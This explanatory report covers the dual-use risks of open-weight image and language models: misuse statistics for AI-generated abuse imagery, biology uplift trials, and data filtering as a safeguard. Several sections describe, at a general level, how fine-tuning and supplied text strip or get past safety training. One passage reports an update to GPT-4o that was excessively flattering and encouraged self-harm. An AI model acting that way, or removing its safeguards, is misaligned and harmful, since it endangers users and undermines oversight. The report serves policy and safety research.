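# Controlling dual-use capabilities in open-weight image and language models

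## Image generators, language models and what open weights change

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights, the trained numbers that determine how it responds, can be downloaded, run and altered by anyone. Users reach a closed-weight model only through a service that its developer controls. Language models, which write text and computer code, and image generators, which make pictures from written descriptions, come in both forms. Most people use them for work or amusement, but some use them to do harm, for instance to make sexual images of a classmate or to get help with a weapon. Developers can watch for such use and stop it when the weights are closed, but mostly cannot when they are open, so they have to deal with the danger before release by limiting what the model learns, suppressing what it has learned, or withholding the weights.

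How far any of that can work depends on where the abilities come from.

### How the two kinds of model learn

A language model begins as a network with random parameters. Its developer splits a large body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and has the network predict each token from the ones before it, adjusting the parameters slightly after every batch to make the correct token more probable. This first phase, pretraining, covers trillions of tokens. According to Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a model acquires most of its core knowledge during this phase. For example, a network that learns to predict the text of chemistry textbooks well picks up some chemistry. A much shorter phase of training, on sample conversations and ratings of answers, then makes the model behave as an assistant and refuse certain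 requests. The model still has the knowledge it acquired in pretraining, and that knowledge is hard to remove.

Image generators mostly work by diffusion, which means learning to remove noise from pictures. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, set out the design from which Stable Diffusion, an early and very widely used open-weight generator, grew. An image encoder and a matching decoder compress pictures and restore them; at a compression factor of eight, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64. A text encoder turns the caption into numbers. Between the text encoder and the image decoder sits the denoising network, which learns what things look like. In training, the developer takes a captioned picture, compresses it, mixes in random noise, and has the network predict that noise with the caption as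 a guide. Training drives down the quantity

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\, t,\, \tau_\theta(y)) \rVert^2\,\right]$$

where $z_t$ is the compressed picture at noise level $t$, $\epsilon$ is the noise in it, $y$ is the caption, $\tau_\theta$ is the text encoder, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's guess. In words: the average squared gap between the real noise and the guess.

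To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise. In each round, the network predicts the noise, guided by the user's prompt, and the program subtracts some of it. After the last round, a clean compressed image remains, and the decoder expands it into pixels. Older diffusion models took 25 to 1,000 rounds. Alibaba has cut one of its recent models from 40 rounds to 4, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.0 doubles compression*.

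An image generator trained this way can combine things it learned separately. A user who asks for an otter made of stained glass will probably get one, even if no training image showed one. A developer who removes one kind of image from the training data therefore still has to consider what the model could produce by combining the kinds that remain.

The distinction between image generators and language models is becoming less clear. Willison (2025) reported in *Qwen-Image* that Alibaba built its Qwen-Image generator on top of a language model that also reads images. Nvidia's first image generator, released in November 2026, generates an image token by token, much as a language model generates text. But Faisal (2026) notes in *Nvidia Releases Its First Image-Generating AI Model* that most open-weight image generators in wide use are still diffusion models.

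### Fine-tuning and adapters

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of data. It uses the same procedure as the original training but costs far less, because the model already has its general abilities and needs to learn only the new part. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a technique from September 2022 that teaches an image generator one subject from as few as three to five pictures. A potter could use it to generate images of her own mugs on a beach or on the moon.

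Fine-tuning can produce an adapter instead of a whole new model. An adapter is a small add-on file of trained parameters that changes a model's output without changing its original weights. The common type adds corrections to some of the network's large tables of numbers, each built from two thin tables. A 4,096 by 4,096 table holds about 16.8 million numbers, while two thin tables of 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096 hold about 131,000 in total, less than 1% as many. People train, post and swap these files easily, and one hosting site reported that its users trained 446,000 of them in 2024.

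### Dual use, uplift and safeguards

A dual-use capability is one that has both legitimate and harmful uses. The same knowledge of how locks work helps a locksmith's apprentice and a burglar.

Whether a model makes the burglar more dangerous is a separate question about uplift, which is how much a model improves a person's chance, speed or scale of doing something, compared with the tools they would otherwise use. Suppose amateur bakers make a good loaf in four out of ten attempts with a cookbook, and in six out of ten with a cookbook and a language model. The uplift is two good loaves per ten attempts, regardless of how well the model explains baking. If the bakers had made six good loaves with the cookbook alone, there would be no uplift.

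A safeguard is any measure that makes harmful use harder. For example, a developer that does not want a model to reveal how films end could train it to decline, which puts the safeguard in the weights, or run a second program that removes endings from its answers. The difference hardly matters to users of a hosted service, who encounter both safeguards together, but it matters a great deal once someone downloads the weights, because they can then run the model without the second program.

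Tamper resistance is how much further training or other alteration a safeguard withstands before the capability returns. Suppose a developer removes a model's ability to play chess. Resistance is low if fine-tuning on twenty games restores the model's old strength, and about as high as possible if restoring it takes as much training as teaching chess to a model never trained on it.

### What a hosted service controls

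The company that runs a hosted model decides who gets an account, checks inputs and outputs, and can change these controls quickly. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes the protections on the image generator in ChatGPT. A language model first reads each request and refuses those that break the rules. A second model then checks the text together with any uploaded picture, and later checks the finished image before the user sees it. For biological misuse, OpenAI also uses automated systems and human staff to review conversations afterwards, and suspends some accounts that show a continuing pattern. Every image carries an invisible watermark.

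OpenAI tested this arrangement with prompts that it wrote to produce forbidden images. With one of the two models behind the service, 1.09% of the prompts put a forbidden image on the user's screen, 21.9% were blocked, and the rest produced a harmless image. For sexual prompts, the figures were 0.52%, 89.1% and 10.4%. OpenAI graded the results with its own automated system, and because the prompts were hostile, the rates cannot be applied to everyday use. It is also unclear what the generator would have drawn without the blocks, since some take effect before it runs. But blocks stopped about 90% of the sexual prompts that did not produce a forbidden image, and they depend on software around the generator that a downloaded copy need not include.

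### What the developer gives up by publishing the weights

A developer can publish filters alongside an open-weight model, but anyone who runs the model on their own machine can easily switch them off. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* argues that filters are still worth supplying, because they protect against accidents and unskilled misuse and honest companies can build them into their products.

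A user cannot simply leave out safeguards built into the weights, but can train them away. The Institute reports that a few dozen training examples are enough to undo current fine-tuned safeguards in minutes. NTIA's *Public Safety*, a 2024 US government review, cited a cost of under $200 for removing the safety training from one of Meta's language models without loss of performance. Fine-tuning for an innocent purpose can also weaken refusals. Users can also alter a model to add abilities that the developer never put in. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make removing them laborious.

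Closed-weight models are also vulnerable to all of this. Users trick them with cleverly worded prompts, and researchers have stripped safeguards using the fine-tuning services that some companies sell. Unlike the developer of an open-weight model, however, the company can inspect the training data its customers send and respond when it finds a problem.

A developer that releases a model's weights may never find out how people use it. The developer has no record of prompts, no customers to identify and no accounts to close. OpenAI's open-weight language model, gpt-oss-120b, was being downloaded more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote in early 2026, but a download count doesn't show what people do with the copies.

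A developer cannot recall an open-weight model after releasing it. Casper and colleagues compare gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, with OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a closed-weight model. OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o after outside testers found the updated model excessively flattering and inclined to encourage self-harm. If GPT-4o had been open-weight, every downloaded copy of the faulty version would have kept working. A developer can still slow the spread of a faulty open-weight model by halting downloads, and can try to make it obsolete by releasing a better version.

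Finally, people share altered versions of models. Kamachee and colleagues describe a chain from the developer to hosting sites, then to people who modify the model, and then to the makers of simple apps. Modifiers also post their versions for others to modify again. One person with some skill can thus remove a safeguard for thousands who have none. Tampering takes few resources, but it matters more that someone has to do it only once. The same sharing also spreads useful improvements and safety research, which is a large part of the case for openness.

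### DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion 1

Two image generators from 2022 illustrate the contrast. OpenAI introduced the first, DALL·E 2, to a limited number of trusted users in April. In *DALL·E 2*, the company reports that it had removed the most explicit images from the training data, filtered prompts and uploads, and used both software and people to monitor for misuse. In May it began admitting up to 1,000 people a week from a waiting list. Jang (2022) reported in *DALL·E 2 research preview update* that, among the first 3 million images, the system had flagged fewer than 0.05% of those users downloaded or shared publicly, reviewers had confirmed about 30% of the flags, and OpenAI had closed the accounts responsible. The company had also improved its text filters.

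Nobody could compile such figures for Stable Diffusion 1. Stability AI and its partners released it to researchers first and then, on 22 August, to everyone. That day Willison (2022), in *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, described it as similar to DALL·E but "completely open source". The model was a file of a few gigabytes and needed 6.9 gigabytes of graphics memory, so a good home computer could run it. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* mentions a licence that made users responsible for ethical and legal use, and a classifier, on by default, that removed unwanted images, with settings users could readily adjust. Kamachee and colleagues judge that neither safeguard was a substantial barrier. Users could turn the classifier off, the licence was in effect unenforceable, and Stability AI reported no testing for sexual images of real people.

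Fine-tuning from a handful of photographs soon followed, in September, and widened the possible targets from celebrities to anyone with a few pictures online. Volunteers published versions of the model trained further on sexual images, then interfaces that required no technical knowledge. Models derived from Stable Diffusion 1 became effective tools for making AI-generated intimate imagery (sexual images or video of a real person made with AI without that person's consent). Researchers got some sexual content past DALL·E 2's filters, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used DALL·E 2 at scale against particular people.

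Open weights do not explain the whole difference between DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion, because their training data also differed. OpenAI had filtered its images, whereas Stability AI used a loosely curated web collection that contained sexual images and child sexual abuse material. An open release of a well-filtered model might have gone better, but we cannot tell how much better from these two cases, because no one released DALL·E 2's weights or kept Stable Diffusion's private.

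The two models were also withdrawn differently. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists a November 2025 notice that DALL·E 2 would be removed from the company's API for outside developers, and Notebookcheck confirms the removal on 12 May 2026. Runway, one of the companies behind Stable Diffusion, took an early version off a hosting site in August 2024, two years after the release, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. That removed one source of new copies but did not affect existing ones.

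### Open-weight models in late 2026

Several recent image generators run on modest equipment. Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.1 has 7 billion parameters and works on consumer graphics cards, according to gen-ai.news' *Alibaba's open-weight Qwen-Image-2.1 claims to beat closed models* (2026). Black Forest Labs' FLUX 3 Image Klein has 5.6 billion. Both models can create and edit pictures, and both accept several reference pictures at once (ten for Qwen-Image-2.1). According to gen-ai.news' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026), one use of these references is to keep a subject consistent across images. In 2022, people needed fine-tuning to do this. The Chinese company MiniMax released H3-Image in November and claims it can generate a very high-resolution picture in under ten seconds, as reported in TechNode's *MiniMax releases H3-Image weights, says model can generate 4K images* (2026).

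Nvidia's Nemotron-Labs-Image-30B-A3B has about 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active at a time, and Nvidia's reference setup uses four data-centre graphics cards, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *英伟达开放新生图模型权重，完整框架部分评测超GPT Image 2* (2026). Its licence permits only non-commercial research and evaluation.

Among language models, Willison ran the 27-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 on a laptop in November 2026. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek's R1 are older, but anyone who has a copy can still run them. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed-weight ones by 6 to 12 months. If that gap holds, a dangerous ability that first appears in a closed-weight model with filters will be available in an open-weight model without them within about a year, unless developers find a way to leave it out.

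## What the models add to harmful projects

A developer who wants to keep a model from helping people do harm first has to identify the harm, then estimate how much the model adds to it. When someone uses an image generator to make a sexual picture of a classmate, the picture itself is the harm, and the generator does almost all the work of making it. If someone asks a language model how to grow a pathogen, the model provides text, but the person still needs materials, equipment, practical skill and some luck to hurt anyone.

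As evidence of harm, investigators can count the abusive images that come to light. Biological attacks are too rare to count, so researchers watch volunteers attempt a proxy, a harmless task that resembles the dangerous one.

### Counting abusive images

Two organisations publish regular counts of AI-generated child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the CyberTipline, which takes reports from technology companies and the public. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, has analysts who examine online material and judge whether it is illegal.

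NCMEC received 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and, according to its *Generative AI (GAI)*, 1.5 million in 2025. These reports do not necessarily involve AI-generated images. Kamachee and colleagues note that the earlier figures also cover grooming guides and apps that "undress" people in photographs. Amazon sent 1.1 million of the 2025 reports, none of which contained enough information to act on.

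Riana Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* explains that the reporting form has a single "Generative AI" box, which companies tick for different reasons. Amazon ticked it when a scan of its training data turned up an apparent match with known abuse images. The company told Bloomberg that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material, and that its deliberately broad scan had produced many false matches. Before Bloomberg published this in January 2026, a newspaper report and a press release for a Senate bill had presented the report numbers as a surge in AI-generated images.

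NCMEC later changed the 2025 total on its page to "more than 400,000", apparently by leaving Amazon out. The reports divide like this:

| What the report concerned | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| CSAM found in AI training data | 12,000+ |
| A user making or possessing AI-generated CSAM | 7,000+ |
| A user trying to make it from an uploaded file and a text prompt | 30,000+ |
| A user altering or engaging with a CSAM file with AI, no text prompt included | 145,000+ |
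| Other exploitation, such as through chat | 3,000+ |
| AI involved, but its role unclear | 200,000+ |

About half of these reports lack information on what the AI did, and only some 7,000 concern a user who clearly made or possessed AI-generated CSAM. But companies miss many AI-generated files. NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000 AI-generated images and videos in the reports they received from 2023 to 2025, while the companies had labelled only about 11,000. Even the larger figure is a small share of the total, as the reports from 2025 alone contained 61.8 million files of all kinds (NCMEC, 2026).

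The CyberTipline is an especially poor guide to the misuse of open-weight models, because someone who runs an image generator at home appears in its figures only after a company notices images they have shared or somebody reports them.

IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) reports 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos for 2025. "Realistic" means that a viewer could not tell them from photographs or real footage. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* separately lists another 81 AI-generated images, such as cartoons. AI-generated images made up about 1% of all the abuse images the charity acted on that year.

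The IWF counted 14% more AI-generated child sexual abuse files in 2025 than in 2024 (*‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high*, 2026). Reports, each of which can cover many files, rose by 154%, from 193 to 491 (*Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%*, 2026). Analysts found 13 AI-generated videos in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025, and put 65% of the 2025 videos in the most severe legal category. If the IWF counted both years in the same way, still images must have fallen by about a third, from roughly 7,000 to 4,586.

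The IWF assessed 6,310 illegal AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, 40% more than in all of 2025, bdnews24.com reported in *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026). That figure covers only still images, according to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми* (2026). The comparison somewhat overstates the growth because 2025 was a low year for stills, but the monthly rate has nearly doubled even compared with 2024.

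Many of these images show real children. NCMEC knows of more than 275 direct victims identified in 2024 and 2025, and in many cases the offender was someone in the child's life. In Britain, children made 420 reports of faked sexual images of themselves in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of those fakes may have been made with ordinary editing software.

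Figures for AI-generated intimate imagery of adults are older and rougher. Kamachee and colleagues cite the research firm Graphika, which found that 34 services offering it had more than 24 million unique visitors in September 2023. They also cite an estimate by the security company ActiveFence that online threads about making such images of private individuals rose by 400% between 2022 and 2023. Neither figure measures how many images were made or how many people were harmed.

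### Which video models people use

None of these counts shows which model made an image. For video, Kamachee and colleagues tried to find out which open-weight models matter most. In October 2025 they picked ten families of general-purpose video generators, each downloaded more than 10,000 times from a large hosting site in the previous month. They then counted search results for each family in six Reddit forums (three devoted to sexual content), among altered models on a sharing site and an archive of it, and among videos on the sharing site.

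Each model family's score is its share of the sexual results divided by its share of the other results. A family with 40% of the sexual results and 16% of the others scores 2.5, so it appears in sexual settings two and a half times as often as its popularity elsewhere would predict.

Two model families accounted for 86% of the results in the sexual forums. One of them had 62% of the results for sexual models on the sharing site and its archive, and 94% of the sexual videos on the sharing site. It also had 91% of the non-sexual videos there, so much of that dominance reflects its general popularity. It is the only family that scores above 1 in all three settings. The evidence is weaker for the three other families that the researchers describe as disproportionately sexual in use. One of them scores 0.04 in the forums, 2.33 among the altered models and 0.17 among the videos.

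The bigger problem is that the study counts sexual content in general. Searching for non-consensual material would have been legally and ethically hazardous, so the researchers assumed that a model popular for sexual content is also popular for non-consensual sexual content. That is plausible, but they could not check it. Search results also measure how often people mention or post something, not how many victims there are. The team looked at more than 50 sites, apps and chat servers but could get usable counts from only a few, which leaves out private channels. The study also left out videos that people make by adding extra software to an image generator.

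Closed-weight models matter too. On the same forums, a closed-weight generator whose company deliberately allows sexual video accounted for 12.7% of the sexual discussions. Still, if the finding is even roughly right, the choices of a few developers affect a large part of the misuse.

### More output at lower cost

People could make fake sexual images long before 2022. The older methods Kamachee and colleagues describe were photo editing, which took time and practice, and early AI tools, which often gave unconvincing results. Image generators removed most of the effort, so the natural measures of their uplift are the volume and cost of fake images.

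Suppose 200 people in a city would make a humiliating fake picture of somebody if it were easy. Four have the skill to do it with editing software, and each makes one picture a month. With an image generator, 100 can do it, and each makes five a month. The total rises from 4 pictures a month to 500, a 125-fold uplift, even though no picture is worse than what a skilled editor could have made.

Suppose a safeguard deters nine in ten of those users. The ten who get around it make 50 pictures a month, so the safeguard prevents 450 a month, even though anyone testing it would find that it can be bypassed. But with open weights, one of the ten may post a version of the model without the safeguard, and then the other ninety start making pictures again.

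Kamachee and colleagues point to online piracy as evidence that inconvenience deters people. Research found that removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11–14%, although determined users could still find it. The analogy is loose, because film fans have a legal alternative, unlike someone who wants to humiliate a classmate. But they also report that many of the people who make these images are themselves minors, and a teenager acting on impulse may well give up at the first obstacle.

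Some misuse of language models also shows uplift in volume. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. Attackers had combined automated tools with cheap open models, or with illicitly resold access to other models. The agency considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not novel, and said that good security practice would prevent nearly all it had seen. It is hard to say how much of this uplift comes from open weights, because attackers who lost the open models could still buy access to others.

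### A higher chance of a rare success

The right measure of what a model adds to biological weapons projects is how much it raises the chance that someone succeeds, not volume. Most attempts fail, but a single success could be a catastrophe.

Suppose a weapon takes three steps, and a novice has a one-in-ten chance of getting through each. The chance of completing all three is 1 in 1,000. If 50 novices try over a decade, the chance of at least one success is

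$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{50} \approx 5\%.$$

If a language model doubles a novice's chance of completing each of the first two steps but doesn't help with the third, each novice's chance of success rises to 4 in 1,000, and the chance of at least one success in the decade rises to about 18%, because modest gains on individual steps multiply. But if novices cannot do the third step at all, their chance of success stays at zero however much the model helps with the first two.

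Nobody could measure this uplift from the record of past attacks. Even with the model's help, more than 80% of decades would pass without a successful attack, so a decade without one could not show whether the model was harmless or had nearly quadrupled the risk.

The benefit of an imperfect safeguard is also harder to estimate here. If it stops 45 of the 50 novices at random, the chance of a success falls from 18% to about 2%. But the people who get around a safeguard are probably more capable than the rest. If the remaining five are each ten times as likely to succeed as the average novice, the chance is about 18%, the same as without the safeguard.

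### Watching novices in a laboratory

Researchers have to watch people attempt each step to find out what a model adds to it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind at the time. Earlier laboratory studies were small, short or both.

The team recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. From June to August 2025, participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a working laboratory on five tasks, which included measuring tiny volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive and joining pieces of DNA. Together, the tasks resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions,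 and had to choose their materials from a stock list that included things they did not need. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

The language-model group could use the best models then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous biology questions. In that respect, the models were close to open-weight ones.

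The main test was whether a participant completed the three central tasks. Four people with language models did so (5.2%), as did five without them (6.6%), a difference chance could easily explain. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%.

The models did seem to help with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the language-model group succeeded, against 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The language-model group also succeeded about six days sooner. Across the tasks, it had higher completion at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the fact and estimated that a language model multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42. The 95% interval is 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with either a slight hindrance or a doubling.

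Models that beat experts on written biology tests helped novices so little partly because they made mistakes at critical steps. In the DNA task, they often proposed incorrect sequences and materials, and novices could not tell. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single language model, probably because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it. People may also have used the models badly. Two in five never uploaded an image, although in the cell-growing task, those who used the models more did no better.

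The trial cannot rule out a substantial effect. Few people completed the central tasks, far fewer than the researchers had planned for. If language models had doubled the odds of completion, a trial with so few successes would have detected it only 36% of the time. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and did not ask anyone to combine the tasks into one continuous project. They warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

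The trial's result also dates from the summer of 2025, which makes it a poor guide to the best closed-weight models of December 2026, though it may be a fair guide to open-weight ones. If open-weight models trail by 6 to 12 months, they reached the level of the trial's models some time in the first half of 2026. The result would then show roughly what open-weight models added to a novice's laboratory work this year, but it would be little help in predicting what they will add next year.

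### Written tasks and newer models

The results were quite different for tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) is another randomised comparison of novices with and without language models, this time on written questions and coding problems. Access to the models raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper reports an odds ratio of 4.16, which corresponds to accuracy about 3.5 times as high. The exception was a test of long-form virology answers, where novices with models scored 0.534 and those without scored 0.582.

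These results are compatible with those of the laboratory trial. Written tasks test what a language model can supply, while laboratory work also takes practical skills, such as recognising sick cells and keeping a dish sterile. From a large gain on written questions, a developer can tell that the model could remove one obstacle, but not how many others remain.

Later models do better at planning. In Anthropic's trial of its Claude Mythos Preview model, participants prepared virology protocols with the model's help. *Section 2*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card, reports that plans made with the new model had 4.3 critical failures on average, compared with 6.6 for the older Claude Opus 4.6. This is a clear improvement in a few months, but no one produced a complete protocol. The model is also closed-weight, and the task again involved no laboratory work.

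### What would count as serious uplift

For images, people disagree about how much misuse to accept. *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* reports that Hannah Swirsky, the IWF's head of policy, wants companies to build tools that people cannot abuse to make CSAM. Kamachee and colleagues ask developers only to make abuse substantially harder. Taken literally, Swirsky's standard would rule out publishing the weights of almost any capable image generator, because fine-tuning can restore the ability to make CSAM. The researchers' standard allows publication but doesn't specify how much harder abuse must be, and current statistics are too coarse to settle that.

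For biology, people do not even agree on what to measure. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a primary term on the grounds that it does not specify the study design, the quantity measured or even the direction of the effect. Hong and colleagues likewise see no consensus on how much help to a novice would be meaningful.

One of the trial's researchers, writing for the evaluation group METR (2026), gives 15 percentage points as an example of a larger effect that a future trial might find. That would more than triple the success rate, from 6.6% with the internet alone to 21.6%. In the invented weapon example, the change would be enormous. The real danger would depend on how many people try and how much of a real project the laboratory tasks represent, and no trial measures either.

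The risk also depends on whom the models help. Novices are numerous and easy to recruit, but the smaller number of people with some training start much closer to success and can spot a wrong answer. The September 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* calls the laboratory evidence mixed and suggests that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. If that is right, a trial of novices could produce reassuring results while the models were already helping the people whose uplift matters most. The METR post calls for researchers to start piloting expert trials now, but acknowledges that these are harder to staff, score and run responsibly.

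Even the novice trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. A METR author therefore proposes running large trials about twice a year, with quicker knowledge tests for each model in between. If a trial found a danger, the company would tighten the safeguards on a model already in use. The author acknowledges that this plan works only for releases a company can reverse. A developer publishing weights has to determine beforehand whether the model would be dangerous in the hands of today's novices and of the more capable users who will have it in later years.

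## Withholding dangerous knowledge from a language model during training

One way to stop a published model from giving dangerous help is data filtering, in which the developer removes material on the dangerous subject from the training data so that the model never learns it. The filter has to run on hundreds of millions of documents before pretraining starts. A developer who later finds that the filter missed something must train the model again or use weaker remedies.

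### Filtering whole documents

Several companies have said that they filter their training data, but O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. The team therefore trained its own 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same data. They wanted to filter out knowledge relevant to biological weapons, and as a proxy they used related topics that experts consider fairly harmless.

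The filter has two stages. First, a program searches each document for key terms, which a language model had extracted from about 24,000 documents on the proxy topics. This search takes little computation, so the program can run it on every document. A document with fewer than two of these terms goes straight into the training data, as about 92% did in the main phase of pretraining. Then a small classifier reads the remaining documents and estimates whether each is really about the topic. This keeps in the training data, for example, a news story that happens to mention pathogens twice. The classifier used 0.83% as much computation as training the model.

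The strongest version of the filter discards every document the word list catches, without using the classifier. It removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase of more instructive text. A weaker version, which used the classifier to restore some documents in the final phase only, removed 4.96% of the documents in that phase. Both versions discard a lot of harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that even the classifier is right about only 44% of the documents it flags when set to catch 98% of the relevant ones.

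To measure the models' knowledge, O'Brien and colleagues started from a public test with four options per question. Always picking the longest answer would score 46% on it, against 25% for random guessing, so the researchers made two stricter versions. For the first, they dropped questions that other language models could answer from the options alone. For the second, they showed the model no options and measured the probability it assigned to each answer separately. The filtered models scored at about chance on the second version. On the first, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models that had received a safeguard after training.

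The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. The researchers acknowledge that removing one document in twelve may still have effects that such tests don't detect. Their models were also weak for their size, because the team stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on the original biology test.

### Further training and supplied text

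The team then attacked its own models by fine-tuning them on the proxy topics for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Safeguards added after training had typically failed within a few hundred steps. The filtered models improved on these topics, but according to a summary by O'Brien (2026), the study's lead author, they stayed well below the unfiltered model. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia text did not restore the filtered knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts a trained model's processing of harmful topics.

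This resistance is less impressive when measured in money. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one of these fine-tuning runs costs about $50 in computing time. (It also describes the attack as recovering the lost performance, which does not fit O'Brien's account.) O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could easily run several thousand, but they expect the data to be harder to obtain. The proxy collection and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and a collection of truly dangerous text would probably take more expertise. As with other tampering, though, only one person has to do the work.

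Filtering gave no protection when the prompt contained the missing information. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer easily with the summary of a scientific paper, but not without it. The filtered models did well when given the summary. Adding circuit breaking helped, because those models mostly failed to use the summary. But an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied text defeated every model the team tested.

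In 2025, the team thought this weakness mattered little, because a person who can find the right paper can also read it. O'Brien no longer accepts that argument. He can program, but he still gets "tremendous uplift" from AI agents that run his experiments around the clock. By the same reasoning, a capable agent could be very useful to an attacker who supplies the papers it never saw in training. He now says filtering alone is insufficient for open-weight models and worries that the original paper was "too rosy". In the University of Oxford's announcement of the study, Casper said that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training. The results did not fully support this claim, because fine-tuning improved the models' scores.

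The researchers also tested whether adding false information to the training data would work better than filtering alone, and found no convincing gain. They had a language model rewrite the proxy documents with errors, subtle in one version and blatant in another, and mixed the results into the final phase of training. The trained models seemed slightly slower to learn the true facts during an attack, but the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that the biology-like text taught the models enough about the field to guess better. The language model also rewrote each document separately, so the errors probably didn't form a coherent false account.

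Filtering also seems to work better for some targets than others. Other researchers who removed toxic text from training data sometimes produced models that were easier to trick into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because a model needs no precise knowledge to be rude or to comply with a bad request. A laboratory technique, by contrast, consists of exact facts that appear in a small share of documents.

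### Filtering single tokens

Filtering training data by whole documents is imprecise. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) reproduces a training text on hydroponic farming that mentions *E. coli* in passing. A document filter has to either keep that mention or remove the entire text. Keeping the mention may matter, because models learn from fragments. OpenAI's early GPT-2, for example, learned some basic French from occasional French phrases on English pages.

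Rathi and Radford filter individual tokens instead. A small classifier marks the tokens to withhold. It reads the text in both directions because only the surrounding words show whether "virus" is a medical or a computing term. In loss masking, the model reads a marked token but isn't trained to predict it. The alternative, removal, also masks the loss but replaces the token with a blank placeholder, so the model never sees it. Removal makes the text choppier but was much more effective.

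Rathi and Radford chose medicine as the subject to remove because their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show any skill at dangerous tasks but could learn some medicine. They aimed to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology, a closely related subject. That overlap makes medicine a demanding proxy for dangerous knowledge, though it is probably easy to label. Rathi and Radford warn that their labelling method might not work as well for a more specialised subject.

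The experiments used models of 521 million parameters, with 3% to 50% of the training tokens filtered out. When both methods reduced medical knowledge equally, token filtering consistently preserved more knowledge of biology than document filtering.

The researchers express the size of the effect as a "compute slowdown". They measure the filtered model's loss on medical papers, which is a score for how badly it predicts the text, and estimate how much computation an unfiltered model would have needed to reach the same loss. For the largest models, the slowdown was more than 7,000-fold with token removal and about 30-fold with document filtering. A model trained for 7,000 hours with token removal would therefore predict medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained for one hour. With document filtering, it would match an unfiltered model trained for about 230 hours.

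The 7,000-fold slowdown is probably a rough figure, because it seems to lie beyond the range the study measured. At the usual ratio of text to parameters, training the study's largest model takes a little under 1,000 times as much computation as training its smallest. The trend is clearer than the exact number, since both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew.

The filtered models also lacked medical knowledge when questioned, scoring around chance on two medical exams. A language model judged the token-filtered models' open-ended answers to common health questions far less correct than the unfiltered model's. The paper gives the difference as a factor of 10 in one place and up to 20 in another. One answer described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria".

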